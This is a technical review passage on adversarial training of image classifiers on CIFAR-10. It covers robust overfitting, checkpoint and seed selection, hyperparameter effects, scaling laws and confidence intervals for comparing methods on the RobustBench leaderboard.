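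In ordinary training, test accuracy typically keeps improving, so researchers train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, clean accuracy also keeps improving, but robust accuracy can fall. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, standard adversarial training gained 1.34 points of clean accuracy between its best and final checkpoints but lost 4.43 points under PGD-20 and 4.97 under AutoAttack. All eight methods gained clean accuracy and lost robust accuracy between those checkpoints.

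Rice and colleagues saw the same decline on three other datasets and with TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it and gave a lower peak. Wider networks were more robust at both their best and final checkpoints, but the gap between those checkpoints remained. The usual remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping early. ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy with early stopping alone. At the end of training, it had 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images.

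Results therefore depend on which checkpoints a paper compares. In the table, TRADES leads standard adversarial training by 1.71 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoints and by 5.44 at the final ones. Comparing an early-stopped TRADES network with a fully trained standard one would increase the lead to 6.68 points.

Early stopping also affected the original TRADES comparison. According to Pang and colleagues, the TRADES code reduces the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, while Mądry and colleagues did not stop early. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped standard adversarial training at its peak, it reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. They report using WideResNet-28-10, whereas the TRADES paper names the deeper WideResNet-34-10, so a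 smaller network may have matched TRADES.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Many papers use the test images to find the peak at which to stop training. This makes the reported accuracy slightly too high, because the checkpoint that scores best on those 10,000 images does so partly by chance. If five checkpoints have the same true accuracy and their scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest score will on average be almost half a point too high.

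Researchers can avoid choosing a checkpoint on the test set by holding back some training images and using those instead. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images and chose a ResNet-18 checkpoint with 53.1% test accuracy, only slightly below the 53.3% of the best checkpoint on the test set. Choosing every method's checkpoint on the test set would inflate all the scores, so part of the error would cancel when the methods are compared.

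The bias from picking the best checkpoint on the test set cancels less well between methods if one fluctuates more than the other. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 extra images labelled by another network, robust accuracy swung widely even after training had converged. It averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a spread of 4.32 points, while the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. A paper that picked this checkpoint on the test set and compared it with a steadier method's average would report a large lead that was partly due to luck.

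### Weight decay, batch size and other settings

Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\omega$, each update without momentum is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L + \omega\,\theta).$$

Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Papers seldom discuss these settings when they compare methods.

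Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, an attack with ten steps of two levels each and five restarts. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

| Change in training | Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | +0.20 | +7.15 | +5.76 |
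| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | −0.07 | +4.52 | +3.47 |
| Batch size from 512 to 128, same learning rate | WideResNet-34-10 | −0.22 | +6.43 | not reported |
| Optimiser from Adam to SGD with momentum | ResNet-18 | −0.68 | +4.71 | +4.47 |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | +0.02 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Batch normalisation from training to evaluation mode | WideResNet-34-10 | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |

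The first four changes hardly affect clean accuracy, so a researcher who tuned a network on clean images alone would not notice that a poor choice had made it less robust. Weight decay has the largest effect on robustness. Raising it from the lowest to the highest of the three common values adds 5.76 points under AutoAttack, more than 14 times PIAT's lead over CFA. A larger batch does less harm if the learning rate grows with it. Scaling both by four left PGD-10 accuracy only 1.11 points below the result for a batch of 128. The Adam result is weaker evidence because Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for that optimizer.

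The batch-normalisation row shows the effect of running the attack during training with the network in evaluation mode rather than training mode. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. The mode affects robustness much less than weight decay does, but it could by itself account for a clean-accuracy gain of about one point from a new method.

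Pang and colleagues also tested the friendly adversarial training of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, which stops the training attack soon after it succeeds. In otherwise identical ResNet-18 experiments, one version raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 46.6%. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so that test alone would have understated the loss of robustness.

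The apparent advantage of TRADES also shrinks when both methods are trained with matched settings. On RobustBench, the TRADES network scores 9.04 points higher under AutoAttack than the network from Mądry and colleagues. Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 with both methods at a weight decay of 0.0005. Standard adversarial training reached 52.19% and TRADES 53.83%, a lead of 1.64 points. With batch normalisation in evaluation mode, the lead was 1.87 points. TRADES still seems to help, but most of its lead on RobustBench came from other differences in how the two networks were trained.

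### The trade-off as TRADES moves along it

With $p(x)$ for the network's output probabilities and $\beta$ for the weight on stability, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large if an attack can change the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$. They trained ResNet-18 with ten values of $\beta$ at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and tested each network using PGD-20 with a step size of 0.003. The last column below shows the gain in robust accuracy divided by the loss in clean accuracy, both measured from the previous row.

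| $\beta$ | Clean | PGD-20 | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Over the whole range, the network gives up 9.59 points of clean accuracy for 24.11 points of robust accuracy. The first points of robustness cost little and the last ones a lot. If attackers alter a share $q$ of all images, overall accuracy is

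$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attack}}.$$

By this measure, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 helps once attackers alter more than 14% of images, but raising it from 4 to 5 helps only once they alter more than 75%. A method that gains half a point of robust accuracy and loses a point of clean accuracy may therefore achieve no more than TRADES with a larger $\beta$.

The shape of this curve depends on the task and the data. On handwritten digits, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same change in $\beta$ lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.56 points. On CIFAR-10 with far more training images, the trade-off almost vanishes over part of the range. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million synthetic images. Raising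 $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31% and was highest at $\beta = 3$. The ResNet-18 sweep therefore describes one network trained on 50,000 images and cannot settle the theoretical dispute over whether robustness must lower accuracy.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 robust models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar architecture, using published clean accuracies for the ordinary networks. The robust models averaged about 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 7.59 points lower than the ordinary networks, so they made roughly two and a half times as many mistakes.

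For 55 of the 96 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one. He matched WideResNet-70-16, for example, to the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. For the 41 exact matches alone, the average gap was 7.92 points, so the substitutions do not seem to have distorted the result much.

The accuracy gap between a robust network and an ordinary one depends on which figure is used for the ordinary network. Bunzel gives 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, taken from the paper that introduced the architecture, but RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy is 3.56 points behind the first figure and 2.34 behind the second. The robust network also had 20 million synthetic training images that the ordinary networks lacked. An ordinary network trained with those images might be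 more accurate, so even the larger gap could understate how much robust training lowers clean accuracy.

The gap also varies widely around the average, from 0.11 to 15.76 points. A system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one apparently has the smallest gap. Its accuracy is 95.23% on clean images and 68.06% under AutoAttack.

### What raised the record

The most robust models of recent years have improved on both measures, mainly through more training images and larger networks. The table lists selected results in order of publication. The last result is from Wu and colleagues, and the rest are from the RobustBench leaderboard as of 2 April 2026.

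| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES, $\varepsilon = 0.031$) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.88% |
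| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2024 network with 58.09% scores highest among the entries that the leaderboard lists without extra images, real or synthetic. Five years of better methods and larger networks added about five points to the TRADES result, while models trained with extra images gained more than 20.

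Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same 2020 paper show the effect of extra data most directly. The one trained with additional real images had 5.81 points more clean accuracy and 8.68 points more robust accuracy. Real photographs that fit the ten classes are limited, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images in a series of small steps. These models can be trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, as in the certified training of Altstidl and colleagues.

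Wu and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic images by varying only their share of the training data. With CIFAR-10 images alone, their network had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, clean accuracy was 94.40% and accuracy under attack was 73.77%. With synthetic images alone, accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 73.56%. The network was a vision transformer, which splits an image into small patches and learns how they relate. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the effect may be smaller for a WideResNet.

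The quality of synthetic training images matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 trained on 100 million synthetic images has 63.44% robust accuracy. A 2023 network of the same design, trained on 20 million images from a better diffusion model, has 67.31%, although other training settings may also have changed.

Larger networks are more robust when the training data stay the same. In a 2021 paper, three networks were trained with 100 million synthetic images. An 18-layer residual network reached 58.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.44%, and WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights as WideResNet-28-10, reached 66.11%.

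### The current best results

Bartoldson and colleagues' model leads the April 2026 leaderboard. The MeanSparse version of the same network is second because RobustBench ranks models by the best known attack. Bunzel, writing later in 2026, found that no model on this list was published after 2024.

Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2, which has 302 million weights and splits each image into 2×2-pixel patches, is not on the leaderboard. It beats the leaderboard's top model by 1.26 points under AutoAttack and 2.08 points on clean images, though it was trained on a sixth as many synthetic images, from a less accurate generator. Their paper gives the AutoAttack result as 74.97% in most places and 74.94% in its main table, a difference of three images. They used the last checkpoint instead of picking the best one, which removes one source of bias. But AutoAttack is the only attack they report for their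 final models. An attack designed for these models might lower their accuracy, as one did for MeanSparse by more than two points.

Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by almost three points, from 72.17%. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the longer run takes 43 hours at the reported speed for a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

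### Scaling laws for robustness

To estimate how far more data and computation could raise the record, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. They trained eight WideResNets on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. For a perfect generator, their main formula has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

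where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ remains however large both become. For imperfect generators, $B$ and $E$ are larger. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the constants from some of their generators, and the formula also predicted the losses for two others fairly well.

The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so with ten times the computation, the network should be about three times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million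 weights, which reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. This is good evidence that the formula works within the range they studied.

Their longer-range predictions are less certain. The fit levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best model. Even at $10^{25}$ operations, their three fitting methods predict different losses for the same generator (0.50, 0.61 and 0.63).

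The laws also describe only WideResNets trained with one recipe. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues did better with fewer and lower-quality synthetic images, so a different architecture can apparently change the laws' constants. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures because scaling alone is impractical.

### Attacked images that people misread

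A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack, including 632 that it misclassified even without the attack. Three people labelled the attacked versions, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

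People correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. If people also correctly labeled every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.54 points. It lowered people's accuracy on these images by about 25 points compared with the originals, which is roughly 6.6 points on the full test set. The other three points or so come from images they mislabeled even without an attack.

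Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable object of another class. The rest did not clearly show any class.

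All three people belonged to the research team, and other labellers might do better or worse. The attacks were also designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people within the same eight levels would presumably succeed on more images, so human accuracy under a true worst-case test could be well below 90%. The 90.46% figure is also an overestimate because it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right.

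Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them barely changes, going from 16.75 to 16.97 points. Invalid images are therefore a reason not to expect 100% accuracy, but they don't explain why the network is less accurate than people.

Scoring above the ceiling near 90% is mathematically possible. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 54 levels apart, so a classifier could give the original label for every permitted version of these particular images. But to score far above 90%, it would have to label some pictures as cats that most people see as dogs.

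## Random seeds, standard deviations and the size of a real difference

Many leads in published comparisons are smaller than one percentage point, such as PIAT's lead of 0.40 points under AutoAttack. If Liu and colleagues retrained the same networks with different random seeds, every accuracy would change a little, and the ranking might change too. Repeated runs show how large these changes are, and so how large a lead must be to count as evidence for a method.

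### Where the variation comes from

A training run uses random numbers to set the initial weights, order the images, crop and flip them, and choose the starting points of the training attack. The seed fixes all of these choices. The test attack uses its own random starting points, and the 10,000 test images are a sample of all the images that could have been in the test set.

The standard deviation across networks trained with different seeds measures the variation between training runs, and also the attack's variation if it uses new starting points each time. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same 10,000.

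The size of the test set affects the spread between seeds. Suppose each training run has an even chance of classifying each of 2,000 borderline test images correctly, independently for each image. The number it gets right then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 22$ images, or 0.22 percentage points, even if all runs are equally accurate on images in general. Papers on adversarial training report spreads of about this size, so the best of several seeds may have little or no advantage on new images.

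### From three runs to an interval

Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the accuracies of $k$ training runs and $\bar a$ their mean. The sample standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{k}$, and a 95% interval for the method's average accuracy is

$$\bar a \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and, unlike the standard deviation, shrinks with more runs. The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from the t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in $s$. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and 1.96 for a very large number.

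For example, three runs with accuracies of 49.7%, 50.0% and 50.3% have a mean of 50.0%, a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.17 points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 49.25% to 50.75%.

To compare two methods, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between their means. With $k$ runs each and similar spreads, it is

$$(\bar a - \bar b) \pm t_{2k-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

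With three seeds per model and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference is $2.78 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.68$ points. The interval for a 0.5-point lead runs from −0.18 to 1.18, which is compatible with no difference, while the interval for a 0.8-point lead runs from 0.12 to 1.48 and excludes zero.

Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation, because the result depends on what the bars show. In the same example, bars of one standard error stop overlapping at a difference of 0.35 points, which is too lenient. Bars of one standard deviation stop overlapping at 0.60 points, which is close to the right threshold only by coincidence. Bars showing each method's 95% interval overlap up to a difference of 1.49 points, so checking for overlap would miss many real differences.

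Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If $s$ is 0.3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 points, so a very small reported value may be due to chance.

### Two models on the same images

If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ test images correctly, the choice of images gives that share a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

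At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is 0.5 points on the full test set of 10,000 images and 1.6 points on a subset of 1,000. If two such models were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be 0.71 points, so a one-point lead would be inconclusive.

On this benchmark both models face the same images, and their errors overlap heavily. An image that fools one robust network usually fools another. A paired comparison makes use of this overlap by ignoring the images on which the models agree. If only model A gets $b$ images right and only model B gets $c$ right, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

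$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how much robust networks agree on which images are hard. On a sample of 500 images, the average rank correlation between 16 networks' results on individual images under AutoAttack was 0.82. If this can be treated as an ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, two networks with 50% accuracy would disagree on about 9% of images, or 900 of the 10,000 test images.

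Suppose exactly one of two models, A and B, is right on 900 of the 10,000 test images: A on 485 and B on 415. A leads by 0.70 points with a standard error of 0.30, so the 95% interval excludes zero. If the two models' results were treated as independent, the standard error would be 0.71 and the interval would include zero. Readers can rarely do the paired calculation from a published paper, because it requires the result for every image and not just the two totals.

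### Four neighbours on the leaderboard

RobustBench lists the networks at ranks 40 to 43 with AutoAttack accuracies of 57.81%, 57.71%, 57.67% and 57.61%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, and the table gives no standard deviation or number of runs. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy equals 20 test images.

Most of the ranking of these four sets of weights on these 10,000 images is probably real. AutoAttack is also random, but its results vary little between seeds. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on a WideResNet-28-10 and found an average accuracy of 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or less than two images. Still, the second and third entries are only four images apart, and another attack seed might close that gap.

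If the first and fourth networks disagree on about 900 images, the first network's 20-image lead has a standard error of 30 images, so the first network might not beat the fourth on new images. The 95% confidence interval for the lead would exclude zero only if the networks disagreed on no more than about 100 images. At the expected rate of disagreement, the test set would need roughly 86,000 images for the interval around a 0.20-point lead to exclude zero.

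The figures are even weaker evidence about the four training methods. If repeated training gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two single runs of equally good methods will often differ by up to 0.55 points. The networks also have four different architectures, from a variant of ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, and the one in third place had extra training data. The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves, but this checks the given weights and does not repeat the training.

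### How much repeated runs differ

The score from a single run of PGD-20 probably varies more than the score from AutoAttack, because the attack's success on an image can depend on one lucky starting point. In the contest run by Madry and colleagues, an attack with ten restarts caused the model to misclassify about 180 more images than a single run did. If 400 images depended on the starting point, and each had a 50% chance of being misclassified, the score would have a standard deviation of about ten images, or 0.1 percentage points.

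Repeated training usually produces a larger spread. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 21 methods, mostly fast ones that use a one-step attack. They trained every method with seeds 0, 1 and 2 on the same schedule and chose checkpoints using 1,000 held-out training images. For 18 of the 21 methods, the standard deviation under PGD-20 was between 0.07 and 0.53 points, with a median of 0.20. Standard adversarial training reached an accuracy of 46.74% ± 0.15 under PGD-20 and 44.33% ± 0.08 under AutoAttack.

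Clean accuracy often varied much more across seeds than robust accuracy did. The method FGSM-CUAP, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.15 points under PGD-20 but 2.10 on unaltered images. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, so runs with different seeds may have ended at different points on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. If two methods each had a standard deviation of 2.10 points over three seeds, their mean clean accuracies would have to differ by more than about 4.8 points for the 95% confidence interval of the difference to exclude zero.

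Two other works report three-run results for new methods and for baselines trained in the same way. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis on how the loss used in training relates to classification error, derives a new loss for adversarial training and compares it with TRADES on three architectures. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, introduce RAAT, which applies weaker attacks to training images near a decision boundary and trains for consistent outputs on blends of attacked images. On ResNet-18, the baseline closest to RAAT in AutoAttack accuracy is Cons-AT, which trains for similar outputs on two attacked versions of each image. The intervals in the table were calculated from the published means and standard deviations using the formula above.

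| Comparison under AutoAttack | New method | Baseline | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss against TRADES, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.77% ± 0.08 | 57.05% ± 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.42 to 1.02 |
| New loss against TRADES, WideResNet-34-20 | 57.41% ± 0.06 | 56.70% ± 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.95 |
| New loss against TRADES, WideResNet-28-10 | 55.79% ± 0.06 | 55.19% ± 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.22 to 0.98 |
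| RAAT against standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 47.94% ± 0.25 | 46.74% ± 0.37 | 1.20 | 0.48 to 1.92 |
| RAAT against Cons-AT, ResNet-18 | 47.94% ± 0.25 | 47.72% ± 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.31 to 0.75 |

Zhong's gains are small but probably not due to the choice of seeds, especially since they appear on all three architectures. RAAT clearly improves on standard adversarial training, but its lead over Cons-AT could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues report this lead as a 0.46% improvement, which is relative to Cons-AT's accuracy and equals 0.22 percentage points.

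Under a Carlini–Wagner attack, RAAT leads Cons-AT by 1.70 points, with an interval from 1.26 to 2.14. The results across seeds therefore strongly support a gain under one attack, but that gain almost disappears under another. More seeds make the average score under an attack more precise, but they cannot correct the bias of an attack that misses vulnerable images.

### Runs that collapse

The formulas above assume that runs scatter around a typical value. Training with a one-step attack can violate this assumption by causing catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the attack it trains on. Pan trained ResNet-18 against plain FGSM and saw accuracy under a ten-step attack fall from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In three runs with different seeds, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21.

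Checkpoints saved every 100 batches show why training does not prevent the collapse. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, and evaluated networks along the line from this average to the collapsed weights. Robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, while the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. Because the loss was so flat in this direction, training barely pushed the weights back.

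More elaborate one-step methods collapse on only some seeds. Pan designed one that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and trained it with four seeds. A second version adds a guard that replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. The table gives test accuracies. For the runs that did not collapse, the AutoAttack figures are rounded from their mean of 50.67%.

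| Seed | Clean, no guard | PGD-50, no guard | AutoAttack, no guard | AutoAttack, with guard | Did the guard act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.84% | 54.94% | about 50.7% | 50.19% | No |
| 1 | 92.58% | 25.62% | 7.57% | 50.40% | No |
| 2 | 92.37% | 24.61% | 7.48% | 50.61% | Yes |
| 3 | 79.28% | 54.98% | about 50.7% | 50.60% | No |

Without the guard, two of four runs collapsed and the other two averaged 50.67% AutoAttack accuracy. The mean of all four runs, 29.1% with a standard deviation of about 25 points, is a less useful summary because no run was close to it. The t-interval would run from −10% to 69%, and negative accuracies are impossible.

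Published averages can hide the same pattern. Pan and Yao report 32.46% ± 25.27 under AutoAttack for the ELLE method. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give this result. By the same reasoning, the third run would have had about 42% under PGD-20, so it is hard to tell from ELLE's PGD-20 result of 48.89% ± 5.98 that one network had almost no robustness. This reconstruction assumes that the two good runs were alike, but it also fits the clean and PGD accuracies.

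Pan's guarded method had no collapse in four runs, but this would happen about 5% of the time even if each run had a 53% chance of collapse. In general, $k$ runs without a collapse give a 95% upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$ on the collapse rate. It takes 29 such runs to bring the limit below 10%.

Two collapses against none is also weak evidence on its own that the guard works. If the guard had no effect, both collapses would fall among the four unguarded runs 21% of the time. Seed 1 also survived in the guarded version even though the guard never acted, so something else must have changed. Pan notes that adding measurements during training alters the sequence of random numbers, which changes which seeds collapse, so two runs with the same seed are the same only if their code is also the same.

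A controlled pair of runs gives better evidence for the guard. The runs were identical for the first 18 epochs and differed only in the size of the drop that would trigger a reset. With a threshold of eight points, the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, but with ten points, the guard acted one epoch later and the network finished with 7.94%. The guard can rescue a run, although this doesn't show how often it will. It also works only if the collapse is visible in the network's accuracy on held-out images. One unguarded network still had 59.2% accuracy on those images under the ten-step attack when its test accuracy under PGD-50 was only 25.6%.

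### Best seeds, unequal tuning and copied baselines

Reporting only the best of several seeds inflates a result in the same way as picking the best checkpoint on the test set. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of three runs is on average 0.25 points above the mean. The effect is far larger for methods whose training can collapse. If half of all runs fail, the best of four will be a successful run 94% of the time, but someone who trains a single network has a 50% chance of success.

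Leaderboards are open to this bias because they accept one network per entry. RobustBench lists two networks from the 2020 paper whose TRADES settings Zhong followed, at 57.20% and 56.86%. Zhong's three-run averages for the same architectures are 57.05% and 56.70%. Each listed network is about one standard deviation above Zhong's average, which could be due to selection, chance or a small difference in training.

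Tuning also inflates scores by chance, which gives a tuned method an advantage over a baseline that gets only one attempt. If a researcher tries 20 settings that make no difference, with one run each, the best will still beat the average by about 0.56 points at the same standard deviation.

Pan's comparison has some of this imbalance. The weights for the guarded method's two output penalties came from small sweeps, while the figures for the other methods come from Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used common training settings. The guarded method averages 50.45% ± 0.20 over four seeds. Its lead over LIET, a one-step method with 49.99% ± 0.15, has an interval from 0.10 to 0.82 points. Its lead over NuAT, the strongest of the other fast methods at 50.10% ± 0.18, has an interval from −0.03 to 0.73 points. The tuning may have contributed to both leads, and the intervals do not account for it.

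Comparing many methods also produces false discoveries. Twenty-one methods form 210 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about ten of the 95% confidence intervals for the differences would exclude zero. A researcher who reports only the largest difference should expect it to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

Copied baselines cause a larger problem. The next table compares results for standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ from five papers.

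| Source of the result | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Pan and Yao, three runs | 46.74% ± 0.15 | 44.33% ± 0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, best checkpoint | 50.29% | 46.33% |
| Wang and colleagues, three runs | – | 46.74% ± 0.37 |
| Pang and colleagues | – | 48.51% |

The AutoAttack results span 4.23 points, more than ten times the larger of the two standard deviations. Differences in training settings presumably account for most of this range. A new method scoring 47% would appear to beat one published baseline by 2.7 points and lose to another by 1.5, even though both baselines have the same name. The error bar of 0.08 points applies only to one group's settings, so it doesn't justify using that group's result in another group's comparison.

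Wang and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by training four baselines themselves. They also compare their method with 11 others, using the best available checkpoint for each, whether from its original paper, another paper or their own reproduction. This favours the other methods, so weak copied baselines alone do not explain the lead of 0.90 AutoAttack points over the most robust of them. But the results in this comparison have no standard deviations, and different settings could still account for part of the lead.

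A single figure can make an unstable method look reliable. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that FGSM-RS, the random-start method of Wong and colleagues, scored 46.29% under PGD-20 at both the best and the final checkpoint. In Pan and Yao's experiments, the same method scored 48.38% ± 5.28 over three seeds. The results do not contradict each other, because the training schedules differ, but identical best and final scores show only that robustness did not decline in that one run.

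### What additional seeds cost

Pan and Yao report that standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 took 6,954 seconds, just under two hours. The table gives the total training time for comparing two methods that each take this long, and the lead one needs over the other for a 95% interval on the difference to exclude zero.

| Seeds per method | Total training time | Lead needed, standard deviation 0.2 | Lead needed, standard deviation 0.3 |
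|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 hours | 0.86 points | 1.29 points |
| 3 | 11.6 hours | 0.45 points | 0.68 points |
| 5 | 19.3 hours | 0.29 points | 0.44 points |
| 10 | 38.6 hours | 0.19 points | 0.28 points |
| 20 | 77.3 hours | 0.13 points | 0.19 points |

Adding a third seed helps more than adding any later one, but three seeds are still few for a claim of a half-point lead. If a method's true lead equals the value in the table, the measured lead will fall below it about half the time, so only about half of such experiments will produce an interval that excludes zero.

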